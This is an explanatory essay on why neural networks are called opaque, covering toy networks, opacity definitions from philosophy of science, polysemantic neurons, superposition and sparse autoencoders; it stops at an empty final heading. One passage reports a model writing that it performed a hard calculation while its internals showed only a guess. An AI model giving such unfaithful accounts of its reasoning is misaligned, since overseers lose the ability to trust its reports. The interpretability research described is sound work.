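# The opacity of neural networks, in principle and in practice

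## What can be seen inside a trained network

An artificial neural network is a computer program that uses a long list of numbers to turn an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers by adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs come close to the desired ones. Neural networks recognise faces, help to steer cars and, in the form of large language models, generate the replies of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers often call them opaque, or "black boxes", because nobody can fully explain why the numbers in a large network lead to one output and not another, even though anyone with a copy of the network can read every number in it.

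### A network small enough to work by hand

A network's parameters, or weights, are the numbers set during training. A neuron is a unit that multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, sums the products, adds one more parameter (its bias) and passes the total through a simple fixed rule. The result is the neuron's activation. One common rule leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative totals into 0. Neurons sit in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its inputs. A forward pass is one run through all the layers, from input to output.

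Suppose that a staircase has a switch at the top and another at the bottom, and that the lamp shines when exactly one of them is up. Write A and B for the switches, with 1 for up and 0 for down. Two neurons, P and Q, and an output neuron are enough to compute the state of the lamp:

- P = 1×A + 1×B + 0, with negative totals turned into 0
- Q = 1×A + 1×B − 1, with negative totals turned into 0
- Output = 1×P − 2×Q + 0, where 1 means that the lamp shines

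| A | B | P | Q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A short explanation covers all nine of the network's parameters. P counts the raised switches. Q is active only when both are up, and the output neuron then subtracts it twice, which cancels P's count of 2. A reader can check this by holding Q at 0 and working through the table again. The outputs become 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the remaining network only counts raised switches.

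Training can find such numbers by gradient descent. Suppose the output neuron's weight for Q starts at −1 instead of −2, while the other eight parameters already have the values above. With both switches up, the output is 2 − 1 = 1 when it should be 0. A common measure of the error, called the loss, is the square of the difference, which here is 1. By calculus, the slope of the loss with respect to this weight is twice the difference times the activation of Q, or 2×1×1 = 2. Because the slope is positive, raising the weight would raise the loss, so gradient descent lowers the weight by a small fraction of the slope. With a fraction of 0.1, the weight moves from −1 to −1.2 and the output drops to 0.8. A second step brings the weight to −1.36 and the output to 0.64, and after 21 steps the output is below 0.01. Real training adjusts all the parameters together, usually from random starting values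 and with a new batch of examples at each step.

Nothing in this procedure refers to counting switches or cancelling a count. That description came from a person looking at the finished numbers.

### The same arithmetic at full size

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each one an identifying number. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which becomes "un", "h" and "appiness", numbered 359, 71 and 66291. The model has a learned list of numbers for every token, and a stack of layers revises these lists. In each layer, an attention step mixes in information from earlier tokens, so that "bat" can lose its animal associations if "baseball" came before it, and then a step made of neurons follows. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token in its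 vocabulary. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the next forward pass begins.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* shows how large such a network can be. The Chinese company presented it in July 2026 as the largest open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone may download. Its published specification lists 2.8 trillion parameters in 93 layers. In 92 of these layers, the neurons are divided into 898 groups, called experts, of 3,072 neurons each, which makes about 254 million neurons. For each token, a small router in each of these layers selects 16 experts and two more are always active, so only about 5 million neurons and 104 billion parameters take part. At one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, a single output token takes roughly 208 billion operations, not counting the extra work of attending to earlier text. A person doing one operation per second would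 need about 6,600 years.

K3's neurons are slightly more complicated than the staircase network's. Each computes two weighted sums, g and u, squashes both and multiplies the results. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper on running the model efficiently, gives the rule as 4 tanh(g/4) σ(g) × 25 tanh(u/25), where tanh and σ are standard S-shaped functions. For g = 1 and u = 2, the activation is about 1.43, which a pocket calculator can confirm. The other steps of the forward pass are just as explicit.

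Other open models are similar in size. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them for each token, and has about 72 million neurons by the same calculation. Amazon's Ergo, launched in December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion per token, according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*.

### What developers decide

Developers specify much of how a network is built and trained. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), sets out the architecture (the kinds of layer and the connections between them), down to the 20 rounds of a normalisation procedure that keeps one set of connections stable. The company also chose the method for updating the weights and the training data, which came to 33 trillion tokens for the larger model. The main training objective of a language model is simply to predict the next token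 from those before it. Later stages have more specific aims. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, first on selected examples and then by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make highly scored outputs more likely. It then trained a single model to match the specialists.

None of these decisions specifies which neurons should detect what, or the steps by which the model should add two numbers or recognise a joke. The computations that do these things result from the weight adjustments, so people in the field like to say that models are "grown, not built". Emmanuel Ameisen, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used nearly the same words on a podcast from the publisher O'Reilly: nobody writes out by hand what should happen in each case, so the finished model comes with no explanation of how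 it works.

The phrase is fair as a description of the weights, but it misleads if it suggests that developers merely wait to see what training produces. They choose the data and the rewards, and can train again if they dislike the result. This lets them steer a model's behavior without knowing how the weights produce it.

### Full access without an explanation

An investigator who has a network's weights can record every activation during a forward pass. They can also set any neuron to 0, as with Q above, to test what depends on it, and run the same input as often as they like. DeepSeek wrote its software to make repeated computations agree to the last bit, so any difference between two runs must come from something the investigator changed. By contrast, neuroscientists' instruments sample or blur the activity of a living human brain, and no brain returns to exactly the same state for a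 second trial.

The investigator may still not know why the model answered as it did. In the staircase network, "1 + 1 − 1 = 1" and "Q is active only when both switches are up" are both true of Q, but only the second helps explain the lamp. A complete recording of K3 supplies about 208 billion arithmetical statements like the first for every token, but not the explanatory ones. Keller and Eisenmann describe this gap using a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who held that a full account of an information-processing system covers the problem it solves, the procedure it follows and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Engineers understand the chips, and the matrix multiplications that turn input into output are fully defined, but the learned procedure, the equivalent of "count the switches, then cancel a count of two", remains hard to find. Even the problem is less clear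 than it looks, because models trained to predict tokens turn out to have abilities that nobody could have foreseen from the objective, the data and the architecture.

Size makes this worse but does not account for it. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons and called its type "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". Even if each neuron could only be on or off, there would be about 10^154 possible patterns of activity, far too many to examine one by one. An investigator has to break the activity into parts that make sense separately. Single neurons are the obvious candidates, and they work well in the staircase network. In the 512-neuron model, however, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One proposed reason is superposition,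 the hypothesis that a network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons by having several properties share the same neurons.

### Holding the weights and reading the replies

All of this requires a copy of the weights. Developers of models such as Claude, GPT-6 and Gemini keep the weights private, so everyone else can only send text and read the replies. Open-weight models can be studied more closely. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI published the weights of K3.1 Pro, a version of K3 with further training, in November 2026. Someone who has a model's weights may still lack the hardware to run it. The most compressed version of Ergo needs at least four Nvidia GB300 processors, according to Mint, and the full-precision version needs sixteen.

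Another network for the staircase lamp shows how much the difference in access matters. Let P = A − B and Q = B − A, again with negative totals turned into 0, and let the output be P + Q. For switches that are fully up or fully down, the outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 0, as before, so a person who can only flip the switches and watch the lamp cannot tell which network is at work. With both switches set halfway, at 0.5, the original network gives 1 and the new one gives 0. Someone who has the weights can work this out before anybody tries it, whereas an outsider has to think of the test first.

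Outsiders also need the model to stay the same. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), which used language models to imitate survey respondents, compared a closed model with an open one partly because researchers can keep open weights and rerun them indefinitely, while a company may change a model on its servers. However, a developer can release a model's weights without disclosing details of its training. In that study, the closed model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, had a documented knowledge cutoff date, but LG had not disclosed one for the open model.

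Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is useful evidence, but it doesn't make up for a lack of access to the model's internals. In the O'Reilly interview, Ameisen described cases in which a model wrote that it was doing a hard calculation while its internal activity showed only a guess. His team could find this out because it had the weights.

### Features, circuits and mechanistic interpretability

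Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour by reverse-engineering its internal computation. Researchers look for parts that are easier to understand than the whole, work out what each part does and how the parts interact, and hope to use this to explain the behaviour of the entire network. Some of their methods come from biology. For example, they guess what a part does, turn it off and check whether the expected ability disappears.

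A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, whether in one neuron or in a pattern across many. In the staircase network, "both switches are up" is a feature, and Q alone represents it. Ameisen's example from a language model is the idea of someone being tall, which activates the same neurons whether the sentence is in English or in French. Bricken and colleagues treat a feature as a direction in the space of activations, meaning a combination of neuron activations in fixed proportions.

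A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. P, Q and the output neuron form one. Ameisen's team found a larger one by asking a model about Michael Jordan and about an invented "Michael Batkin". One group of neurons promotes the answer "I don't know" by default, and another group, active for familiar names, suppresses it. When the researchers forced the familiar-name neurons on for an unfamiliar name, the model answered anyway. Ameisen said that some of the false answers models give in ordinary use arise when the familiar-name neurons become active by mistake.

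## What it means to call a model opaque

The talk *Interpreting opacity* remarks that leading designers of neural networks call their own systems inexplicable, although they can know everything that goes on inside them. They could even print a record of the computation behind any output. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that such a record amounts to a formal proof that the input leads to that output. A definition of opacity therefore has to state which knowledge the designers lack.

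### Humphreys's definitions

The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the term "epistemic opacity" (opacity to knowledge) in work on computer simulations. He wrote in 2004 that many simulations are opaque because "most steps in the process are not open to direct inspection and verification" (quoted in Doboszewski and Elder, 2026, *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*). On this account, a process is transparent to someone who can divide it into steps and accept each step both alone and in combination with the others.

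The definition that most later authors cite dates from 2009. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, gives it in full, and it has two parts:

- A process is opaque to a cognitive agent X at a time t exactly when X, at that time, lacks knowledge of one or more of its "epistemically relevant elements".
- The opacity is essential exactly when X's own nature rules out knowing every one of those elements.

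Opacity in this sense is a relation between a process and someone who wants to know about it. The staircase network is opaque to a person who doesn't know what a weighted sum is. It may be transparent to the same person an hour later, although none of its nine parameters has changed. A process can also be opaque to one person and transparent to another at the same time. The essay *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* describes the human computers who calculated mathematical tables for Prony during the French Revolution. Each worker needed to understand only one step, while the mathematician in charge could, in principle, check the entire process.

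Whether a model is essentially opaque depends on the kind of agent trying to understand it. No person could live long enough to work through a forward pass of Kimi K3 by hand, but a computer can repeat one in a moment. Humphreys took seriously the idea of a science that machines could follow and people could not. Greif cautions that opacity can be essential even if knowledge is logically possible. It is enough that the agent has no realistic way to overcome its limits.

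The definition leaves open which elements of a process are relevant, and this depends on the asker's purpose. A tenant who only wants to know when the staircase lamp will be on needs the four rows of the table. An electrician who plans to fit dimmers also needs to know what happens when a switch is halfway up. Stein and Raidl (2026) note in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that, for simulations, some authors count only the computational steps as relevant, while others include the modeller's assumptions and choice of parameters.

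In cancer genetics, for example, a biologist who wants to know the mechanism of a disease has to match the parts of a model with genes and processes in the cell. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) considers this impossible for large machine-learning models. But if the biologist only wants to sort tumours into types, they can compare the model's results with clinical and laboratory measurements, and its internal parts hardly matter.

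Humphreys also suggested in 2004 that a computation would become transparent if someone slowed it down until a human could, in principle, examine every step. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, gives two reasons to doubt this. Examining the steps might take longer than a lifetime, and a person who finished might still not understand how the steps interact or how much each contributed to the result. The second problem is more serious for neural networks, because more time would not solve it.

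### Later distinctions

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell separated three sources of opacity: corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the scale and complexity of the system. The distinction is useful because each source calls for a different remedy. Publishing a secret system's code doesn't help readers who cannot program, and teaching them to program doesn't make a model with 2.8 trillion parameters simple enough to understand. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* objects that Burrell never defines opacity and that only the third source corresponds to Humphreys's idea. The second objection seems too strict, because someone who may not see the code, or cannot read it, also fails to know relevant elements of the process, which is all that Humphreys's basic definition requires. However, only scale seems able to make the opacity essential.

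The sources of opacity can also occur separately. Courts in the United States use a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. Doboszewski and Elder, drawing on work by Cynthia Rudin, say it is a black box to outsiders because it is proprietary and, judging from its documentation, not because it is complex.

Creel sets secrecy and illiteracy aside and asks what skilled people with full access may still fail to know. There are three possibilities:

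- They may not know which algorithm a program carries out. Climate models, for example, accumulate local fixes that make the software work without any theoretical reason, and these can change what the whole model computes.
- They may not know how the code carries out the algorithm. Cosmologists discovered coding errors in established software only when they ran the same model in two packages, CLASS and CAMB, and compared the results.
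- They may not know what happened in a particular run. Cosmic rays can flip stored bits in a telescope carried by a balloon, and no amount of reading the code would reveal it.

An investigator can follow how the weights of a small neural network turn an image into a classification and still not know which procedure the network has learned. This is like knowing that "1 + 1 − 1 = 1" without knowing that it means "both switches are up". Creel's scheme places this gap at the level of the algorithm, because engineers know the learning algorithm perfectly well but don't know the algorithm the network has learned.

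The philosopher Florian Boge (2022) distinguishes *how* a deep network learns from *what* it learns. Someone may know the training method completely without knowing what the model has learned. Ratti mentions networks that can classify medical images as cancerous or healthy by using non-medical information that happens to be in the picture. Engineers who chose every detail of the training might still not know this. Humphreys later made the related point that the parts of a deep network need not correspond to the variables scientists in the field already use, because features can share neurons. Humphreys and Ramón Alvarado asked whether some of these representations might be permanently unknowable, but they left the question open.

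Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, distinguishes "shallow", "standard" and "deep" opacity. Under shallow opacity, the people whom a decision affects do not know how the system reached it, although the institution could find out. Under standard opacity, the experts do not know either. Under deep opacity, even the experts could not possibly know. Müller's main example of deep opacity concerns data rather than trained networks. Analysts can establish what today's methods extract from an anonymous medical dataset, but they cannot know what a future method, or a combination with another dataset, will reveal about the patients.

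Standard opacity is the least clear of these categories. Müller describes it in one place as a limit on what experts can find out even after research, but elsewhere says that an expert may overcome it. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to fund the research.

These schemes all start with possible causes of opacity, whereas *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?* (Beisbart, 2026) starts with scientists' complaints. Beisbart collected statements by working scientists and found that they describe trouble achieving specific things, such as predicting a model's outputs accurately. Treating these troubles as symptoms, Beisbart concludes that Humphreys's opacity is only part of the diagnosis. Another cause is that researchers currently lack informative higher-level descriptions of their models. For the staircase network, "count the switches, then cancel a count of two" is such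 a description, and a person who has it no longer needs to keep nine numbers in mind.

### Søgaard's test

None of this settles which property of neural networks makes them opaque. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, tries to find out by distinguishing two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives output y for input x. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how, in general, its parameters resulted from its training data. The two missing explanations resemble two ways a doctor could justify a diagnosis, by pointing to a suspicious patch on an X-ray or by mentioning earlier patients with the same symptoms.

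Søgaard tests whether a property of neural networks is sufficient for opacity by adding it alone to a model that everyone considers transparent and checking whether the model becomes opaque. Removing a property from a neural network would be less informative, because the network might stay opaque due to its other properties even if the removed one was also sufficient.

The starting point is two kinds of model, small decision trees and Naive Bayes classifiers. A small decision tree is a set of nested if-then rules. Søgaard's example outputs 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes and 0 for blue cylinders and red boxes. This is the same logic as the staircase lamp, with colour and shape in place of the switches. A Naive Bayes classifier assesses each part of the input separately and adds up the evidence. For example, it can judge whether a film review is positive from how often each word in the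 review occurs in positive and in negative reviews.

| Property | Sufficient for inference-opacity? | Sufficient for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Size: a very large number of parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity: values on a continuous scale instead of separate categories | No | No |
| Nonlinearity: effects that do not simply add up | No | No |
| Instrumentality: internal variables without a predefined meaning | No | No |
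| Incrementality: training on small batches, one after another | No | Yes, unless the order is certain not to matter |

Size can make a model's verdicts hard to follow. If a classifier treats each word separately, its verdict on a short review can be explained reasonably, if crudely, by saying that four positive words outweigh two negative ones. A longer review may contain more relevant words than a person can hold in short-term memory. A decision tree with millions of nested rules has the same problem. Neither model becomes training-opaque, because each parameter is still a simple statistic, such as the frequency of "good" in positive reviews, that a person can calculate from the data.

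A model can use continuous values and still be understandable. Naive Bayes works with continuous probabilities, and people understand small versions of it. Using continuous measurements also doesn't make a rule such as "taller than five feet and older than 15" harder to understand.

Nonlinearity alone does not make a model opaque, since small decision trees are nonlinear and transparent. A typical neuron applies one formula above a threshold and another below it, much like a simple tax system. Søgaard chains two such rules together. If x is above 30, f = 3x + 4, and otherwise f = x. If f is above 15, g = 4f + 3, and otherwise g = x. A reader can work out that g is x up to 15, then 4x + 3 up to 30, and 12x + 19 beyond that. For x = 10, 20 and 40, g is 10, 83 and 499.

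The philosopher John Zerilli argued that a large linear model can be understood piece by piece even when nobody can survey it as a whole, and that nonlinearity makes this impossible. Søgaard responds that a rule that returns "confident" when a probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2 is nonlinear but easy to understand.

Instrumentality means that nobody assigns a meaning in advance to the neurons between input and output. This alone does not make a model opaque, since scientists constantly use variables that stand for combinations of others. Momentum, for example, is mass times velocity, and mass is itself volume times density. A small decision tree is still easy to understand when one of its rules uses mass.

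*Incrementality.* A network's training history makes no difference to its inference-opacity. If random starting values happened to match those of a trained network exactly, the two networks would be equally hard to explain. But Søgaard considers the history decisive for training-opacity. Even a network with two parameters is training-opaque, because thousands or millions of examples may have shifted both parameters in an order that nobody stored. The exceptions are incremental methods that produce the same model whatever order the examples come in, such as the decision-tree algorithm ID5R.

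### How well the argument holds up

A smaller case raises a problem for the verdict on incrementality. A network multiplies its input by one weight, w, which starts at 0. It is trained on two contradictory examples, both with an input of 1, but one with a target of 1 and the other with a target of 0. The slope of the squared error is 2 × (w − target), and each step subtracts a quarter of that slope from w. If the example with target 1 comes first, w rises to 0.5 and then falls to 0.25. In the reverse order, w stays at 0 and then rises to 0.5.

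The result depends on the order, as Søgaard requires, but a few lines of arithmetic explain it completely. So incrementality alone is not sufficient for opacity. The two-parameter network is training-opaque because its history is long and nobody kept the record. The missing record is a practical problem, since a developer can replay the training by storing the starting values and the order of the data and using software that repeats its computations to the last bit, as DeepSeek's does. The length is a harder problem. Søgaard estimates that an account of how n parameters changed over m batches would have to cover at least m × n² interactions, and for a network of K3's size n² alone is about 8 × 10^24.

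A large number of parameters isn't quite sufficient for inference-opacity either. A single neuron could have a million inputs, each from a switch, and a million weights that all equal 1. It would count the raised switches, and an expert who saw the weights could say so at once. The film-review classifier is different because every word has its own weight and no summary can replace the list of weights. A large number of parameters therefore makes a model opaque only when nobody has a short description of what they do together, which is the kind of higher-level description that Beisbart found missing.

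Søgaard considers the objection that the five properties might together cause opacity even if most do not do so alone. One reply is that not all deep networks have all five, since some use only two possible values for each parameter and others leave out the nonlinear steps. Another is that online random forests, which are collections of decision trees updated as data arrive, can be large, instrumental and incremental, yet many people still regard them as transparent. But if size is sufficient for inference-opacity, a large forest must be opaque too, so only small forests support the argument. Small forests show that instrumentality and incrementality together do not cause opacity. Søgaard, however, examines only a few of the 26 possible combinations of two or more properties.

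The remaining reply is empirical. Søgaard found no model in the literature that was both small and inference-opaque, and therefore conjectured that "No small models are inference-opaque". A single good counterexample would refute this, and small networks that resist explanation are candidates, but it is unclear what counts as small. The 512-neuron language model that Bricken and colleagues studied is tiny compared with K3 but large compared with a decision tree that fits on a page. Søgaard concedes that a long enough chain of threshold rules would be opaque, and attributes this to size. That is fair, but if "large" comes to mean too large for humans to understand, no observation could count against the conjecture. To be testable, it needs a numerical limit, such as a maximum number of parameters, or at least a measure of size chosen before anyone looks at the model.

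### Opacity of the learning process

Stein and Raidl use a broader concept, "learning opacity", for a lack of understanding of anything that happens to the weights during training, including where their final values come from, how fast the error falls and why training sometimes fails. Even developers with complete access to the process face it, so secrecy cannot be the cause. Stein and Raidl attribute it to three properties that training shares with complex systems in nature.

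Some systems are sensitive to their starting conditions. A standard example from population biology is the rule that turns x into 4x(1 − x). After ten rounds, a starting value of 0.51 leads to about 0.530, while 0.52 leads to about 0.996. The method of choosing a neural network's initial weights has a comparable influence. He et al. (2015) trained the same network using two initialization methods that differed in one number, and training succeeded with only one of them. For one type of neuron, Glorot and Bengio (2010) found that the choice of method changed the error on new examples by up to 12 percentage points.

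Another property is feedback. The slope that determines how one weight changes depends on all the other weights, and that change alters the slopes for all of them at the next step. Researchers have struggled to find a manageable theory of this process for realistic networks, so they run experiments and generalise from the results, with the usual risks of statistical error.

Training is also highly sensitive to the data. Koh and Liang (2017) altered a single training image too slightly for people to notice, and the retrained model changed its answer on 16 of 30 test images, which nobody could have predicted by looking at the images.

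Stein and Raidl conclude that learning opacity comes from the structure of learning itself rather than from human cognitive limits, and that some of it "may be irreducible". Their argument gives good reason to expect that training will stay difficult to forecast, but it does not establish which explanations are out of reach. The one-weight network has feedback, since each slope depends on the current weight, and its result depends on the starting value and the data, yet a person can follow all of it. These properties cause difficulty when there are a great many weights and steps. Stein and Raidl also define one of the main kinds of missing understanding as the ability to anticipate the outcome without exact calculation, and that ability surely depends on a person's cognitive powers. Researchers who fail to predict a training run may still be able to explain it afterwards by replaying it and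 changing one thing at a time.

### Five obstacles to an explanation

Burrell's sources, Müller's levels and Humphreys's idea of essential opacity together suggest five things that could prevent a particular person from answering a given question about a model.

| Obstacle | What would remove it | Who faces it in principle |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy: somebody withholds the explanation | Disclosure | Nobody |
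| Lack of expertise: the asker cannot follow it | Education, or help from an expert | Nobody who is able to learn the subject |
| Lack of discovery: nobody has found it yet | Research and better tools | Nobody |
| Human limits: no person could take it in | A mind with greater capacity | All humans, but not necessarily machines |
| Computational limits: no efficient method could find it | Unlimited computing time | All humans and all real computers |

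Opacity in practice is opacity that better access, skill, tools or effort could remove. Opacity in principle would remain for a given kind of investigator whatever the access, tools and effort, so the boundary between the two depends on the investigator. A customer with no access or training may face every obstacle in the table, but the first three are still only practical. Opacity in principle begins at human limits for a human expert with every existing tool, and at computational limits for a computer. An imaginary investigator with endless computing time would not face it, provided that the necessary facts still exist.

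If a company has deleted its records of how a model was trained, it can no longer disclose them, and that model's history may be lost to everyone. Better record-keeping would have prevented this, so the loss is not a limitation of neural networks in general.

Human limits and computational limits can each occur without the other. The combination of a safe is short enough to remember but may take ages to find. A computer can produce the complete record of a forward pass immediately, but no human could take it in. A person can ask a computer questions about an explanation too long to read, but they are then relying on the computer for the parts they have not seen, and the process remains opaque to them in Humphreys's sense.

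When a long search for an explanation of a model fails, the failure alone does not show why. Researchers might need a better method, the explanation might be too long for anyone to understand, or there might be no efficient method for finding it. Showing that no efficient method exists takes a proof, or at least an argument that covers every possible method, and such proofs generally concern the hardest cases of a problem rather than one particular model. Until someone provides such an argument, it is safer to say that nobody has found the explanation yet.

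### A refused loan

Müller uses the example of a bank that rejects a credit card application and says only that the system decided so. An applicant who asks why usually wants not only the causes of the decision but also reasons that could justify it, and may suspect that the bank used the wrong reasons.

If the bank uses a simple points table, secrecy may be the only obstacle to understanding its decision. The table might give 40 points for a permanent job, subtract one point for every £1,000 of debt and require a total of 30. An applicant with a permanent job and £15,000 of debt scores 25, and the bank could explain the refusal in a sentence. If the bank instead hands over the formula of a statistical model, the applicant may lack the expertise to read it, but a debt adviser could help.

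Now suppose the bank replaces the table with a neural network. Its analysts have the weights. They can resubmit the application with different entries, and might find that it would have been approved with £4,000 less debt. The applicant then knows what to change, which may be all they wanted to know. But a regulator still can't tell whether the network uses postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity. To find out, the analysts would have to run many more tests and look for the relevant features inside the network. Until they succeed, the obstacle is that nobody has discovered how the network uses postcodes.

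The other distinctions also apply here. If a clerk left a zero off the applicant's income, the explanation is specific to that run, and studying the weights will not reveal it. Explaining why the network treats a certain postcode as a risk requires looking at its training on earlier borrowers.

Suppose next that researchers translate the network into 40,000 overlapping rules, and a computer confirms that the rules match it exactly. An official could look up the few rules that led to one refusal. But Søgaard's phrase "in general" requires understanding the lending policy as a whole, and in this case human limits would prevent any official from doing so.

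Finally, the regulator might ask for the smallest set of entries on this form that guarantees a refusal whatever the other entries are. A form with 40 entries has about 1.1 trillion possible sets, and testing just one can mean considering every way of filling in the rest. Hardness theorems indicate that, for some networks, no efficient method will find the answer, even if it is as short as "this income and two missed payments".

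## Whether single neurons have readable meanings

Each neuron in the staircase network has a job that can be described in one sentence. If the same were true of a language model, researchers could work through it neuron by neuron, and the main difficulty would be its size. In the early 2020s, most interpretability researchers came to believe that language models are not like this, and they based their later methods on that belief. In October 2026, one of the people who had established this view argued that they had misread the evidence.

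### The cat and car neuron

Some neurons in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google introduced in 2014, are easy to label. *Curve Detectors* describes a family of neurons that each respond to curves at a particular orientation. Edges and angles partly resemble curves, so it makes sense that they activate these neurons weakly. The researchers found no meaningful second function for these neurons.

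Other neurons did not fit a single label. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes one, neuron 55 in layer 4e, that responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. AISafety.info's introductory article *what are polysemantic neurons* gives what became the standard interpretation, that as far as anyone can tell, cats and cars share no underlying feature here and the neuron simply ended up responding to both.

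A polysemantic neuron complicates any explanation that relies on it. If a neuron in the next layer has a large weight for 4e:55, we can't tell from the weight alone whether it is there because of cats, cars or both. Bricken and colleagues mentioned the cat and car neuron when they concluded that individual neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding.

### Superposition

Why would training produce such neurons? The superposition hypothesis puts it down to a shortage of neurons, which forces features to share them. Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Toy Models of Superposition* with a small network that squeezes a list of n features into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild the list. Each feature i has a direction wᵢ, which is a list of m weights. The network multiplies each feature's value xᵢ by its direction and adds up the results:

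- h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

To read feature i back, the network takes the dot product of h and wᵢ (it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up), adds a bias and turns negative totals into 0. If every direction has length 1, the dot product is:

- wᵢ·h = xᵢ + the sum of xⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ) over all other features j

The first term is the correct value, and the sum is interference from the other features. Features with perpendicular directions do not interfere, because the dot product of those directions is 0, but m numbers allow at most m perpendicular directions.

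Take three features, cat, car and violin, and two numbers to store them in. Spread the directions evenly, 120 degrees apart, so that cat is (1, 0), car is (−0.5, 0.87) and violin is (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two is −0.5. With biases of 0 and every active feature at strength 1, the network gives these results:

| Active features | Stored numbers | Dot products for cat, car, violin | Outputs |
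|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Cat and car | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a single feature perfectly, because the interference is negative and the network turns it into 0. When two features are present, the network recovers each at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel out, and the stored numbers are the same as for an image that contains none of them.

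Sharing therefore helps only if features rarely occur together. Without sharing, cat and car each get their own number, with no interference, and the output for violin is a constant guess. If each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others, the shared scheme has an average squared error of 1.5p² + 1.5p³, because the error is 0.5 when two features are active and 3 when all three are. Without sharing, the best constant guess is p, and the average squared error is p(1 − p). At p = 0.05, the errors are about 0.004 with sharing and 0.048 without. They are equal at p = 1/3, and at p = 0.5 the error with sharing is more than twice as large. So the hypothesis needs sparse inputs, in which most features are absent most of the time. Real text is sparse in this way, since most sentences don't mention any particular thing, such as a violin.

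If the two stored numbers are neurons, both are polysemantic. The first is 1 for a cat and −0.5 for a car or a violin. Adding more features increases the confusion. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular account of the idea, describes five concepts in two neurons, where dog and heart together could be mistaken for apple. When five directions are evenly spread, neighbouring ones are only 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.31. This interference is positive, so the network needs a negative bias to remove it, but the bias also weakens the correct signal.

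Larger networks have room for far more nearly perpendicular directions, and the number grows exponentially with the number of neurons, m. Two random directions typically have a dot product of about 1/√m, or 0.04 for 512 neurons. These small overlaps still add up. With k other features active, the typical interference is about √(k/m), which for 512 neurons is 0.14 when k is 10 and 0.62 when k is 200.

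### A second network to undo the sharing

If superposition is right, the features still exist as directions in the activations, and researchers only have to find them. To find them, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on a large collection of activations from the first. Its encoder turns the activations into a list of non-negative numbers, with more numbers than there are neurons. Its decoder multiplies each number by a learned direction and adds the results to rebuild the activations.

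Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty, which in the basic version is proportional to the sum of the entries. The penalty is needed because a long list can rebuild the same activations in many ways. In the example above, (1, 0) equals 1×cat, but it also equals 2×cat + 1×car + 1×violin. The entries sum to 1 in the first version and 4 in the second, so the penalty favours the first, which is the true one. The entries come without labels, so a person or a language model has to look at the inputs that make an entry large and propose a meaning.

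Bricken and colleagues tried this on their 512-neuron language model and had a person rate how interpretable the neurons and features were, on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0 because the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, while the median feature from the autoencoder scored 12. Sparse autoencoders became one of the field's main tools, although in practice they reconstruct the activations imperfectly. No autoencoder can recover information that the activations don't contain. In the example, an image with a cat, a car and a violin produces (0, 0), and so does an image with none of them, so no decoder can distinguish the two.

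The success of a sparse autoencoder does not prove superposition. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, an observation about what neurons respond to, from superposition, which is one explanation of it. Suppose a network has two neurons and only two features, with cat stored as (0.71, 0.71) and car as (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't interfere because their directions are perpendicular. A sparse autoencoder could find these directions too. For this reason, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. It cites a 2024 result in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature.

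The observer may also lack the right concept. In a comment on the Alignment Forum post, a hypothetical person who doesn't know about entropy examines an entropy detector. Its reading goes up when a system gets warmer, but also when two gases mix, so the person concludes that it "must be polysemantic".

### The V shape

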